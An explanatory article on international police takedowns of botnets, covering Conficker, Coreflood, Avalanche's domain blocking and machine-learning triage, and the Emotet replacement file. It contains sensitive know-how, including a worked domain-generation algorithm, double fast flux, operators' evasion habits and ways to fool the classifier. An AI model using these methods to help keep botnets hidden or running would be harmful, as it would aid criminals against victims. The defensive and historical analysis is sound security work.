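# Multinational police takedowns of botnets and malware infrastructure, and what they imply for acting against AI systems

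## What is a botnet, and what can be taken away from it?

A botnet is a group of computers that criminals have infected with malicious software (malware) and control together over the internet. Each infected computer is called a bot, short for "robot", and its owner usually doesn't know it is infected. The people who control the botnet, called operators, can make the machines send spam, record their owners' banking passwords, flood a website with traffic until it stops working, or install other criminals' malware for a fee. *Zero Botnets* (Kepner, Bernays and colleagues, 2021) identifies scale as the distinguishing feature of botnets, as one network may contain millions of machines.

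A takedown cuts a botnet's operators off from the infected computers they control. Police forces, prosecutors, domain-name companies and volunteer researchers have carried out takedowns together since the late 2000s. They mostly attack the means of control and leave the infections for later, because the infected computers belong to many people, run varied software and are hard to keep clean one by one. *Beheading Hydras*, by Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, therefore calls the control infrastructure the more attractive target, since most of the harm to outsiders ends when it is disabled.

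### From infection to the first order

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw that let an outsider run code on a Windows computer by sending it a specially crafted request over the network. Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that exploited the flaw, appeared on 21 November. An infected computer in an office could send the request to an unpatched one on the same network and infect it without anyone clicking on anything. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security. Other malware needs a user to click, such as Gootloader, a loader (malware that enters a computer and installs other malware). Its operators hid it behind fake legal documents on hacked websites, according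 to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026).

Conficker switches off Windows' automatic updates and security software and resets the restore point from which the user could recover a clean system. It then has to reach its operators, who send instructions to the bots from a command-and-control server. In many botnets, this server also collects stolen data. Operators can rent it from a hosting company, which keeps computers in data centers for its customers. Every server has an IP address, the number other machines use to reach it. Most malware contains a domain name, such as example.com, instead of an IP address, because a researcher who took the malware apart could read the address and get it blocked. The malware looks up the domain's current IP address in the domain name system, the internet's public directory. When the operators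 lose one server, they rent another and change the directory entry.

A registry runs a whole domain ending, as Neustar ran .biz, and registrars sell domain names under that ending to the public.

Conficker used a domain generation algorithm, code that computes a changing list of domain names, to give each infected machine 250 new names every day. The machine tried the list every three hours. Conficker's creators ran the same algorithm, so they knew the names in advance and needed to register only a few. When a name led to a live server, the machine connected to it much as a browser connects to a website and downloaded whatever was there. It rejected any file without a digital signature, which only the holder of the creators' private encryption key could produce. The first order might only be to install a newer version of the malware, as nearly a million Conficker machines did in early 2009.

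### What the operators need, and what defenders can take

Botnet operators depend on servers, domain names, infected machines, encryption keys, money and people. Defenders have at least one tool against each, but the effects of some tools last much longer than those of others.

Police with a court order can seize a server and obtain its contents. In November 2026 the seized servers of three malware services held more than six million stolen logins, according to Infobae's *Desmantelan redes de malware que robaban contraseñas* (2026). A quicker method is an abuse notice, which tells a hosting company that a customer is using its machines for crime so that the company switches them off. In the takedown of Avalanche, a criminal platform that served more than 20 malware families, police seized 39 servers while abuse notices took 221 offline, according to the Shadowserver Foundation's *Avalanche*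 (2016). Some companies, known as bulletproof hosts, ignore both complaints and police requests, so police target the host itself. Frankfurt police and a Dutch unit shut one down in late October 2026, as Presse Augsburg's *Operation Endgame* reported. But operators can rent servers elsewhere. When the hosting company McColo went offline in 2008, spam fell by more than two thirds, then climbed back as the botnets moved to other hosts.

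Domain names are harder to replace if the malware has them built in. A court can order a registry or registrar to hand names over, and a registry can block names the malware will use in future before anyone registers them. When operators use fast flux, rapidly rotating the IP addresses behind a name, the name is also a steadier target than the addresses. But a seizure depends on the company that manages the name. In 2009 defenders took the domains of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 machines, and its operators regained control by bribing a registrar, as Nadji and colleagues recount.

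Police can act against the infections themselves by sending infected computers an uninstaller, a file that disables the malware or cuts its link to the operators. Whether they can do this depends on the encryption keys. If the bots check signatures, as Conficker's did, police cannot give them orders without the key, even if they control both the server and the domain name. Investigators have to find the key on a seized server or get it from a suspect.

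The money is mostly cryptocurrency, which police can seize once they control the wallet that holds it. In May 2025 they took 3.5 million euros this way in one round of Operation Endgame, an ongoing international campaign against the suppliers of ransomware gangs, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*. By the German authorities' count, Endgame has seized or frozen more than 270 million euros since 2024.

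That leaves arrest, which does the most lasting damage and is the hardest to achieve. The first Endgame action, in May 2024, led to four arrests and the takedown of more than 100 servers and 2,000 domains (Fortune, 2024). By November 2026 courts had issued 47 arrest warrants in the campaign, but Europol announced no arrests in that month's action against 235 servers. TechRadar judges that without arrests such services sooner or later resurface.

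### How a sinkhole works

Most of the operations since 2008 have relied on sinkholing, in which police or defenders run a server (a sinkhole) that receives the infected computers' traffic in place of the criminals' server.

1. Researchers take a copy of the malware apart and extract the domain names it contacts, or the algorithm that computes them.
2. The registry or registrar assigns the names to the defenders, either under a court order or because the defenders registered them before the criminals did. The defenders enter their own server's IP address in the directory.
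3. An infected computer looks up a name as before, receives the defenders' address and connects there. Nothing on the computer has changed.
4. The sinkhole logs the computer's IP address and the time, and sends no orders.
5. The defenders sort the logged addresses by network and pass them to internet providers and national response teams, which can match an address to a customer and send a warning.

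The victim is safer because the malware's operators can no longer send it instructions or use it to install ransomware. If it sends stolen passwords to the same address, they no longer receive those either. But the malware is still there. Shadowserver told the victims of Avalanche that they were now "hopefully shielded" from that one group but still infected, and likely vulnerable to other malware.

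The protection also lasts only as long as somebody keeps the domain names registered. In November 2008 the security firm FireEye registered the names that Srizbi, a large spam botnet, was going to use next. The company could not afford to continue, and after about two weeks the operators regained control of the botnet. A sinkhole also gives only a rough count of infected machines, because many office computers share one IP address, while a home connection's address may change from week to week. This is partly why, a year after Conficker's release, estimates of the number of infected machines behind some six million addresses ranged from five to thirteen million.

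### Who takes part

National police and prosecutors run the investigations and hold the legal powers. In the Netherlands, two police teams worked on Gootloader under the authority of the national public prosecutor's office, according to Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026). Europol, the European Union's police agency, gives national forces a common place to work. More than 100 officers from seven countries ran the November 2025 round of Endgame from its command post, according to CyberInsider. Eurojust does the equivalent for prosecutors and judges, and it planned the June 2026 action jointly with police and judicial authorities, according to its *Operation Endgame continues* (2026). In the United States, the FBI investigates and the Department of Justice goes to court. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit, built the sinkholes for Avalanche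 with its partners and coordinated the work of the registries. It also sends free daily reports on infected machines to national response teams and network owners. Security companies analyze the malware and write the software that removes it. More than 30 public and private partners now take part in Endgame.

### Conficker, 2008 to 2009

Police played almost no part in the first large case. In January 2009 a small company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 Conficker domain names a day at its own expense and pointing them at sinkholes. On 28 January it asked for help from ICANN, which coordinates the global domain name system. Within a week ICANN, the FBI, Microsoft and the registries behind .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz had met in Atlanta, and the registries began to block the names themselves. ICANN waived its registration fees, which no one had asked it to do before. The group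 had doubted that the Chinese registry would cooperate, but it agreed quickly. The volunteers became the Conficker Working Group, and six sinkhole servers collected the traffic.

The worm's creators responded in late February with a version that would, from 1 April, generate 50,000 names a day under more than 110 domain endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to recruit registries in over 100 countries. Most cooperated, though some would not block a name without a court order and a few said their national rules forbade it. Each infected machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so a name the defenders missed would reach about one machine in a hundred on any given day. The new version could also pass updates directly between infected machines (peer-to-peer), which registries could not block.

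In *Conficker Summary and Review*, written for ICANN, Piscitello (2010) concluded that blocking domain names at the registries does not scale, because Conficker's writers could add names and endings more easily than the defenders could block them. The defenders also missed two names, on 10 and 17 March, and more infected machines upgraded.

The group says its main success was that the botnet's authors never gained control of it, and the record is roughly consistent with that. The worst known use came in April 2009, when some machines installed a spam program and fake antivirus software. However, the Rendon Group's account is based on interviews with 15 members, who also reviewed the draft, and it leaves open another explanation, which is that the botnet's authors do not seem to have tried their hardest. The members openly acknowledged that their main failure was leaving millions of machines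 infected. One interviewee described the US government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge" (quoted in Route Fifty, 2011). Nobody had publicly identified the botnet's authors when the study came out, despite a $250,000 reward from Microsoft.

### Coreflood, 2011

Two years later the US government led a takedown itself. Coreflood had been stealing banking passwords for nearly a decade and had infected more than two million computers. The malware kept recording keystrokes even when no server responded, so seizing its servers would not have been enough. On 12 April 2011 the Department of Justice therefore seized five command-and-control servers and 29 domain names, and replaced the servers with substitutes under a temporary restraining order from a federal court in Connecticut. When an infected computer in the United States contacted a substitute server, the server sent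 the malware a command to stop running. The department called these actions the first of their kind in the country. Conficker's defenders had not replied to the bots that contacted them, whereas the government was now sending commands to software on private citizens' computers.

It could do so because Coreflood was old and, unlike newer botnets, did not check that an order came from its real operators, as Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) pointed out. The order was also mild. The malware started again at every reboot and had to be sent the same order again. Owners could opt out, and the government said it would not look at anything stored on their machines.

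The results of the Coreflood operation are unusually well documented because the government had to justify an extension to the court. According to the US *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011), daily requests from infected computers fell by nearly 90% in the United States within ten days, and by more than 75% abroad. These figures measure requests rather than the number of infected computers. The substitute servers sent no stop command outside the United States, so much of the decline must have had another cause. The most likely one is that Coreflood had lost its source of updates everywhere at once, which let antivirus companies catch up with it. The stop command mattered more for limiting damage during the cleanup. A hospital network that found about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers infected could repair them without having to stop a loss of data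 at the same time.

The last step was to remove the malware, which required victims' permission. Neumiller (2011) told the court in *Declaration of Briana Neumiller* that the FBI had tested Coreflood's own uninstall command and offered it to identifiable victims who consented in writing. The FBI eventually removed the malware from 19,000 computers, by which time the botnet had shrunk by more than 95%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle*. In May 2014 the Department of Justice used the same legal authorities and another substitute server against GameOver Zeus, a botnet whose machines passed orders to one another.

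## How were 800,000 domain names taken from Avalanche in 2016?

The 2016 operation against Avalanche covered more than 20 malware families and over 800,000 domain names, compared with one family and 29 names for Coreflood. Most of the Avalanche names had not yet been registered. German police and prosecutors worked with the FBI, Europol and the companies that run the domain name system to block or take over the names the malware would use over the following year. The malware computed these names from the date, so anyone who knew the method could compute the same list in advance.

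### What Avalanche rented out

The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, noticed Avalanche in December 2008 and named it after the mass of phishing emails and fake bank sites it hosted. The sites ran on hacked home computers, so there was no hosting company to switch them off, and defenders had to get the domain names suspended. Avalanche's operators therefore registered their names where complaints got a slow answer or none. In 2010 more than 70% of the names had South Korean or Polish domain endings.

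By then they had begun distributing Zeus, a program that gave its user remote control of a victim's computer, and they later sold other criminals the use of their platform. This history comes from *Behind the Botnet* (Miedema, 2022), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology for which the German police gave Miedema access to evidence from 19 of Avalanche's servers.

Avalanche's administrators advertised on Russian-language forums and rented out two main services: domain name registration and a layered network of proxy servers, which hide where traffic ends up by passing it on to other machines. *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints* (Le Pochat, Van hamme and colleagues, 2020) reports that 21 malware families used Avalanche, with about a million infected machines between them at the time of the takedown. INTERPOL's *‘Avalanche’ network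 dismantled in international cyber operation* (2016) reports at least 500,000 infected computers on any one day.

Miedema found 59 customers in the seized records, who stayed for 168 days on average. They paid $25 or $35 for a domain name and $100 to $150 for a configured server. Miedema divides nearly $60,000 of income by eight months to get $7,500 a month, but the payments run from June 2015 to early April 2016, about ten months, so the figure is closer to $6,000. Either sum is tiny compared with the losses, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Dismantling of International Cyber Criminal Infrastructure Known as Avalanche* (2016) estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars worldwide, while warning that the large number of malware families made an exact figure difficult.

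### Double fast flux

The proxy network had three layers. Victims' computers connected to the first, made up of servers that Avalanche had hacked by exploiting weak passwords. These passed the traffic to 16 more powerful machines that the administrators rented from almost as many hosting companies. Avalanche's central control server and the customers' own malware servers were behind those machines. A researcher who traced an infected computer's traffic would reach only a hacked machine in the first layer, which Avalanche could easily replace.

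Avalanche used fast flux on its domain names and also rotated the addresses of its name servers, the machines that answer when a computer looks up a domain, which is why investigators called the technique double fast flux. From the databases, Miedema reconstructed how it worked for a customer's domain:

1. The customer orders a name. Avalanche registers it through one of nine registrars, deducts the price from the customer's balance, and usually assigns it two name servers under another Avalanche domain.
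2. An infected computer looks up the name, and the domain name system refers it to one of those name servers. The address it receives for the name server belongs to a hacked machine.
3. The hacked machine forwards the question to the second layer, where a server most likely consults Avalanche's database. The answer is one of four addresses, which are also hacked machines.
4. The infected computer connects to that address, and the proxies carry its traffic inward to the customer's server.

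If the computer repeated the lookup later, it would find different machines at steps 2 and 3, so blocking an address achieved very little. The domain name stayed the same, but most of the customers' malware also protected that, using a domain generation algorithm.

### From a date to a list of names

A toy algorithm shows how this works. It writes the date 9 March 2018 as 20180309, divides it by 101 and keeps the remainder, 4. It then repeatedly multiplies by 7, adds 5, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101, which gives 33, 34, 41, 90, 29, 6 and so on. It turns each number into a letter by counting through the alphabet from a = 0 and starting again after z, so 33 becomes h and 34 becomes i. The first six letters spell hipmdg, the next six vfuskx, and the next six zbbvle. On 10 March the starting number is 5, and the list opens with ofdpsn.

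The malware's operator can run this calculation a week early, register only vfuskx under an ending such as .com, and point it at a server. On 9 March every infected computer works out the same list. It tries hipmdg, finds that no such name exists, then tries vfuskx and connects. To keep the computers from reaching the operator, a defender has to deal with every name on the list, because the operator could register any of them. Real algorithms use the same principle with larger numbers and can produce thousands of names a day.

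The algorithms on Avalanche varied. CoreBot produced strings such as 0a85rcbe2wb5n5fkni4i4y.com, while Matsnu joined ordinary words, as in researchmadness.com. Nymaim's names were valid for one day, and Tiny Banker's never expired. But investigators could know all the algorithms' inputs in advance. When the input was a date, researchers who had taken the malware apart could list its names for years ahead. DGArchive, a public collection of such lists, covered more than 80 malware families by 2022, according to *Monitoring Security of Enterprise Hosts via DNS Data Analysis* (2022). By contrast, Bedep, a family that did not use Avalanche, takes exchange rates as its input, so nobody can compute next month's names today.

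### Why Avalanche lasted

Avalanche operated for seven or eight years, depending on when one starts counting, and police investigated it for the last four. Miedema attributes its long survival to the fact that, of the ten resources it needed, only the administrators and their software would have been hard to replace. Hacked servers, domains, hosting companies, payment services and stolen identities were all available elsewhere.

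The administrators could also tell quickly when a proxy had failed or a domain had been blocklisted. Their control server regularly requested a test website through the proxies to check that they were relaying requests correctly. The administrators also copied the public blocklists of Spamhaus, an organization that tracks spam and malware, and found 144 of the 916 domains in one of their databases listed there. The control server appears to have backed itself up to another machine every two hours. When a registrar did not offer to hide the owner's details, the administrators gave fake or stolen ones, using a different identity for each domain.

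Some of these precautions had weaknesses. Anyone tapping one server could use the automatic tests to work out the addresses and roles of others. Of the 3,304 addresses used to log in to the servers, or to try to, 339 were home or mobile connections in the European Union that did not belong to a known anonymizing service. A European court order could have revealed the subscribers.

Miedema's explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has compared Avalanche with a similar service that lacked these safeguards and failed sooner. The investigation was also slow for reasons that had little to do with Avalanche's skill.

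### Four years of investigation

In 2012, German computer users began reporting ransomware, malware that locked their machines and demanded payment. The public prosecutor's office in Verden and the police in Lüneburg, both in Lower Saxony, took the case. They traced the emails carrying the malware to a handful of servers, which changed every week or two. They needed a warrant, often from another country, for each server they wanted to monitor. When they got in, the contents were often encrypted.

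So they mostly watched the connections between servers instead and worked their way inward from the first layer to the second. In 2014 they found a database of 18 million stolen email addresses and passwords, and realized they were dealing with a company that served other criminals. The FBI, which had its own case on behalf of American victims, joined them in June 2015. Together they identified 16 suspects, including two they believed were the administrators, and arresting those two became the main goal. Miedema takes this account largely from a press interview with the German prosecutor, so it reflects the investigators' view of events.

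At about the same time, the Shadowserver Foundation began the technical preparations, which took 18 months. Each registry had to handle a list of domain names under its own ending. Meanwhile, the German authorities analyzed more than 130 terabytes of captured data and identified the structure of the server network.

The police left Avalanche running for so long because they needed to seize the servers and domain names and arrest the administrators at the same time. If they had seized a few servers in 2014, the administrators would have noticed the gap in their monitoring and rented others.

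### The action day

On 28 November 2016 the Department of Justice asked a federal court in Pennsylvania, under seal, for an order against the domains. *Declaration of Special Agent Aaron O. Francis* (Francis, 2016) sets out the FBI's evidence. The case named the defendants only as "flux" and "flux2". The operation ran for three days from Europol's headquarters in The Hague, and the coordinated action took place on 30 November. The partners announced it on the afternoon of 1 December.

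Registries and registrars blocked more than 800,000 domain names across over 60 top-level domains or handed them to the defenders. Police arrested five people, including the two suspected administrators, searched 37 premises and seized 39 servers. Hosting companies switched off another 221 servers after receiving abuse notices. Europol called the operation the "largest-ever use of sinkholing to combat botnet infrastructures", according to Dark Reading's *Avalanche Botnet Comes Tumbling Down In Largest-Ever Sinkholing Operation*.

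The participants' accounts disagree on how many countries took part. INTERPOL counts 30 in the day of action, while the U.S. Department of Justice credits investigators and prosecutors from more than 40. Neither explains the difference, but INTERPOL's figure covers a single day, and the American one seems to cover everyone who cooperated in the case. Shadowserver also gives 30, but as the number of countries and US states where the criminals had infrastructure. Server counts differ too. The Justice Department reports that more than 50 were taken offline, while the seizures and abuse notices add up to 260.

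### Three choices for each name

Police had to decide what to do with every name on the list. Le Pochat and colleagues describe three possible actions:

- **Block the registration.** If nobody owned the name, the registry made it unavailable. This settled the vast majority of cases, with no owner to consult and no server to run.
- **Seize the name and sinkhole it.** If somebody had registered the name and appeared to be a criminal, police took it over through a legal procedure such as a court order and pointed it at Shadowserver's machines.
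- **Leave it alone.** If the owner appeared to be innocent, or was a security organization that had already sinkholed the name, nothing happened.

Many of the sinkholed names went to the Registrar of Last Resort, a nonprofit that Shadowserver had set up to help registries and police deal with abused domains. Avalanche was its first large-scale use. The Srizbi takedown failed because of registration costs and the Mariposa takedown because of a bribed registrar, which shows why such a body is useful.

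### Innocent names on the list

Domain generation algorithms don't check whether someone already owns the names they produce. Nymaim's algorithm produced arbres.com for 9 March 2018, and "arbres" is French for "trees". A short random string is quite likely to be a word or an abbreviation in some language, and an algorithm that joins dictionary words may produce the name of a real business.

The list also included sixt.com, the car rental company's website, although no algorithm had generated it. Nymaim interfered with lookups on infected computers so that requests for sixt.com went to a criminal server. This let the malware's traffic pass through filters that trusted the name. The domain itself was harmless, and seizing it would have shut down the company's website.

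Prosecutors at first sorted the registered names by hand. The numbers for the first three renewals of the operation, as given by Le Pochat and colleagues, are small beside the whole list:

| Registered names on the list | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 (for five years ahead) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent owner | 1,397 | 1,014 | 4,945 |
| Criminal owner | 1,145 | 402 | 1,053 |
| Already sinkholed by others | 1,177 | 594 | 2,293 |
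| Total | 3,719 | 2,010 | 8,291 |

The list for each of the first two years had about 850,000 names, so fewer than one in 200 had an owner. Excluding existing sinkholes, 55% of the owners were innocent in 2017, 72% in 2018 and 82% in 2019. Seizing everything on the list would therefore have harmed more legitimate owners than criminals. The 2019 share may be so high because criminals tend to register a name shortly before they need it, so they would not yet have bought names for 2023. The 2019 figures also depend partly on classifications made by the researchers' own software.

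If investigators took a legitimate domain by mistake, its owner could lose a website and face a slow, opaque process to recover it. Le Pochat and colleagues cite signs that this happened to some owners in the Avalanche operation. The operators could also regain control of infected computers through any criminal domain that investigators left alone, because the takedown had not removed the malware.

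### Sorting the names by machine

Existing software for spotting malicious domains did not help much, because most of it relies on signs that were missing or uninformative here. Some programs detect random-looking names, but an algorithm had generated all of these, so randomness could not single out the malicious ones. Other programs look for malware traffic, but the police were acting before there was any. Bulk purchases, which can identify spammers, were rare because a botnet operator needs so few names. Investigators also could not visit the sites, since a criminal owner might notice.

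Le Pochat and colleagues instead asked how much the owner had invested in the name. A real business tends to register its domain years ahead, renew it, and attract visitors, while an operator who needs a name for one day buys it late and for the shortest period possible. The researchers turned this idea into 36 measurements, including the length of the name, the age of the registration, whether the owner's phone number was valid, how many of the site's pages the Internet Archive had saved, and how often anyone had looked the name up. They then trained a program on the prosecutors' decisions from 2017 and 2018. The program was a series of decision trees, which sort cases through a chain of simple tests, and each tree was built to correct the errors of those before it.

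The program was 93.4% accurate when trained and tested on names from 2017. Accuracy fell to 84.3% when a program trained on the 2017 names was applied to those from 2018, because the owners of both malicious and legitimate names had changed their behavior. Adding a random 15% of the 2018 names, sorted by hand, to the training data raised this to 86.4%. The biggest improvement came from having the program score each name, decide the clear cases and leave the rest to investigators. This combination reached 97.6% accuracy and still saved 66.2% of the manual work.

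The 97.6% figure is the accuracy of the program and the investigators together. It counts every name referred back to the investigators as correct, because their earlier decisions also serve as the answer key. Even at the small error rates reported, the 2018 list would have produced about 23 wrongly seized sites and left about 10 criminal names untouched. Allowing fewer errors meant more manual work. With an error limit of 0.5%, the program could decide only 35.7% of the names alone.

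The police used the program for the 2019 renewal, where it cut the manual work by 76.9%, leaving investigators about 1,400 of nearly 6,000 names to review. There is no accuracy figure for that year because the program had contributed to the decisions it would be checked against.

A criminal who knew how the program worked could try to fool it. The two strongest measurements were the length of the registration and the age of the name at the time of the takedown. To look innocent, an operator would have to buy names years early and keep paying for them, which is expensive and gives police more time to notice. Reduced access to registration records is a more immediate problem, because the program relied on them more than on any other data. Registries began withholding owners' details from the public after the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018.

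### Renewing the block every year

The 2016 list covered one year, so the authorities had to repeat the block before it ran out. In late November 2017 they added Andromeda, a malware family they had left out the first time because a separate investigation into it was still under way. They renewed the block again in 2018. In 2019 they blocked almost two million names, enough to cover five years, which brought the total to more than 4.3 million.

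Most of the infected computers remained infected. Shadowserver's *Avalanche 1,2,3…* (2018) reports about 1.3 million IP addresses a day contacting the sinkholes in the second year and about 1.6 million in the third, and calls the pace of cleanup "disappointingly slow". In January 2020, more than three years after the takedown, machines at over two million addresses were still trying to reach Avalanche. The higher counts don't mean that infections had grown, because the addition of Andromeda brought in many more victims and one computer may appear under several addresses. But they do show that victims and internet providers were removing the malware far more slowly than the police had cut off its operators.

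The defenders could also lose domains they controlled. In August 2018 Shadowserver registered a single Russian domain and discovered enough additional Andromeda victims to push the daily count back above two million. Abuse reports had worked well against Avalanche's servers, but in October a mistaken one caused Shadowserver to lose the domain, cutting it off from these victims for a few weeks. It had recovered the domain by the end of November.

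The five-year block covered names up to late 2024. Unless the authorities extended it, computers still running malware with a date-based algorithm have since been generating names that anyone can register. The 2016 arrests offer only limited protection, because a newcomer could take control of these computers without Avalanche's servers or administrators. They would need the algorithm, which researchers have worked out for many of these malware families, and malware that accepts orders without checking who sent them. The potential damage depends on how many of the machines infected before 2016 are still in use.

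## How did police remove Emotet from its victims' computers in 2021?

The Avalanche operation cut criminals off from infected computers but left the malware running on them. Just over four years later, German and Dutch police went further against Emotet, then one of the world's most widespread malware families. They took over the servers that controlled Emotet and used its own update system to replace the malware on each infected computer with a version that reported to the police. Three months later, that version shut itself down.

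### What Emotet's operators sold

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a banking trojan, malware that steals online banking logins. Its operators later turned it into a loader, charging other criminals to install their malware on the computers it had infected. The buyers included the groups behind the banking trojan TrickBot and the ransomware Ryuk, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), a joint release with Europol.

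Most infections began with an email that looked like an invoice, a shipping notice or news about COVID-19. The email contained or linked to a Word document that prompted the reader to enable macros, small programs embedded in the document. If the reader agreed, a macro installed Emotet, which then spread to other machines on the same network. In 2017, Emotet disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and caused more than $1.4 million in losses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*.

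Emotet's operators worked on a larger scale than Avalanche's. British investigators saw $10.5 million move through the group's accounts on a single virtual currency platform over two years, according to the National Crime Agency's *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021). In the same period the group spent almost $500,000 on its infrastructure, or about $20,000 a month, more than three times what Avalanche's administrators took in from their customers.

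### Why police could not seize domain names

FBI agent Newman (2021) told a federal court in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* that Emotet's operators reached infected computers through three tiers of servers. The first tier was mostly hacked web servers whose owners apparently did not know about the hack, and the operators rented the servers in the other two. The first two tiers relayed encrypted traffic, and the third held the control panels from which the operators sent instructions.

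Avalanche had a similar layout, but its customers' malware looked up domain names. Emotet instead carried a list of dozens of first-tier IP addresses and tried each in turn about every fifteen minutes. There were therefore no domain names for a registry to block or hand over, or for defenders to redirect to a sinkhole. Blocking the addresses would not have worked for long either, because the operators kept changing the servers and a computer needed only one working address to download a new version of Emotet with a fresh list. In *Gefangen im Netz*, the Frankfurt prosecutor Bertram (2022) counts this among the case's main legal difficulties. The German authorities dealt with it through a court order that also covered servers they had not yet discovered.

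Seizing only part of the network would have achieved little. Emotet ran as three separate botnets, each with its own victims, servers and encryption keys, according to the Dutch trade magazine Computable, which interviewed two members of the national police's High Tech Crime team. If police had disabled one, the other two would have kept running. The operators also kept backups that could have let them resume operating fairly quickly, according to the Dutch authorities' statement, reposted by Privacy-Web.

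Police therefore needed to control the servers from which Emotet fetched its updates. They could then use those servers to send the infected computers a file that the malware would accept as genuine.

### How the investigators got in

The German investigation began in August 2018. The Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) learned of a server in Brazil that was distributing malware for Emotet and had publicly readable logs. The logs led to a server in Germany, which prosecutors in Frankfurt put under surveillance. That server yielded no useful leads, but the BKA's analysis of the malware did, and investigators went on to tap many other servers. Some of the servers they found were in other European countries, so Germany asked those countries for data through mutual legal assistance, according to BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021), which summarizes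 the BKA's announcement.

Dutch police opened their own case in July 2019 after a warning from the American authorities. They worked with Cryptolaemus, a group of security specialists who tracked Emotet and published their findings online. The specialists signed confidentiality agreements. The police told them what they saw in the traffic between servers, and the specialists explained the new variants of the malware, about 200 of which were appearing each day. By April 2020 they had a good picture of the infrastructure.

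Some time usually passed between an Emotet infection and a ransomware attack, so the police could sometimes see from the taps that a company was in danger before the attack. If they kept quiet, they would learn more about how the criminals worked, but the company might lose its data. They decided to warn companies as quickly as possible, through covert channels that did not expose the investigation.

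In September 2020 Emotet's operators moved two of their three main control servers from Russia to the Netherlands, which put the servers within reach of Dutch police. Since 2019 Dutch law has allowed police to break into computers when investigating serious crimes, but only on Dutch territory. Dozens of police experts worked on the operation, and they broke in at night, when the operators were less active. They could then watch the operators start new infection campaigns and steal logins, and could see which servers kept the system running.

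The takedown therefore depended on a mistake by the operators. CyberScoop's *FBI leaned on Dutch cops’ hacking in Emotet disruption* reports that the FBI had tracked Emotet since 2017 but could not reach the infrastructure alone, and it describes the Dutch break-in as the decisive move.

### The seizures of 26 January 2021

Europol and Eurojust coordinated the operation, which the Dutch called LadyBird. The BKA and Frankfurt prosecutors seized 17 servers in Germany. Authorities in the Netherlands, Lithuania and Ukraine seized others at Germany's request, and Bertram also lists seizures in the United States, Canada, Britain and France. In Ukraine, investigators took control of Emotet's infrastructure from one of the suspected operators. The National Crime Agency, which led the financial side of the investigation, counted at least 700 servers taken down worldwide.

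Dutch police locked the operators out of the control servers but kept the servers running. Krebs on Security (2021) explained in reply to a reader that the police could not have sent anything to infected computers if every control server had gone offline. Feodotracker, which tracks botnet control servers, listed 98 active Emotet servers before 25 January and 20 shortly after the takedown. It was unclear at first how many of those 20 the police were running.

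### How the police file worked

Dutch and German police had built new control servers together and prepared a file to take the place of Emotet's next update. The BKA confirmed that it was responsible for the file, according to *Here’s How Law Enforcement’s Emotet Malware Module Works (2021)*, and the Dutch police placed it on the servers in the Netherlands. On an infected computer, the replacement worked like this:

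1. Emotet contacts its control servers as usual and downloads the waiting update.
2. The update, which is now the police file, replaces the installed copy of Emotet.
3. The new copy contains a list of police servers in place of the operators' list, and encryption keys that the police hold in place of the operators' keys.
4. The computer starts contacting the police servers, which act as a sinkhole and collect no content.

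The operators could not easily undo this. Even if they recovered an old server, the infected computers would no longer contact it, and the operators' keys would no longer work. Unlike the Coreflood stop command, the Emotet file made a lasting change to computers in many countries. Although a foreign police force had placed the file, the FBI obtained warrants for the computers in the United States as a precaution.

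The police file was a modified version of Emotet. Hasherezade and Segura (2021), analysts at the security company Malwarebytes, examined it and found that on a clean computer it installed itself under a random name, as the original did. Police were distributing it through the same channels that had carried the original. Someone who opened an old Emotet email in February 2021 could therefore still infect their computer, but with the police version, which contacted police servers and received no further malware.

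### How many computers it reached

According to the Justice Department's January figures, investigators used the servers they had entered to identify the IP addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between 1 April 2020 and 17 January 2021, including over 45,000 in the United States. Newman gave the court the same totals in February for a period that ended on 22 January. The Dutch authorities put the number of infected computers at more than a million.

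Far fewer than the 1.6 million infected computers received the police file. By 19 February about 2,000 computers in the United States had received it, roughly 4% of the American total. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* gives a BKA figure of more than 50,000 systems redirected to police servers by mid-April, which is about 3% of the 1.6 million.

These figures do not show that the operation missed 97% of the infected computers, because the larger one covers nearly ten months, during which many owners probably cleaned or replaced their machines, and it rests on IP addresses, which give only a rough count. But a computer received the file only if it was switched on and contacted a server that the police controlled. Newman told the court that thousands of American computers with a known infection had not yet received it, and asked for two more weeks to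 reach them. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* puts the number of computers that removed Emotet in April at roughly one million, which looks much too high and probably repeats an estimate of the botnet's size from before the takedown.

### The shutdown of 25 April 2021

The police file checked the date and time on the computer's own clock. Until around midday on 25 April, it kept Emotet running under police control. After that, it shut Emotet down without further orders from the police. An early report misread the date as 25 March because the code counts months from zero, which makes April month 3.

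Hasherezade and Segura found the shutdown routine very simple. It deletes the Windows service that runs Emotet in the background and the registry entry that starts it automatically, then ends the program. It also tries to move the Emotet file to a temporary folder, but this step fails, so the operators' program file stayed on the disk, though nothing could start it automatically. Bertram describes the file as remaining in quarantine. On 16 April the BKA had published a signature, a pattern that security software uses to recognize a file, to help people clean their systems.

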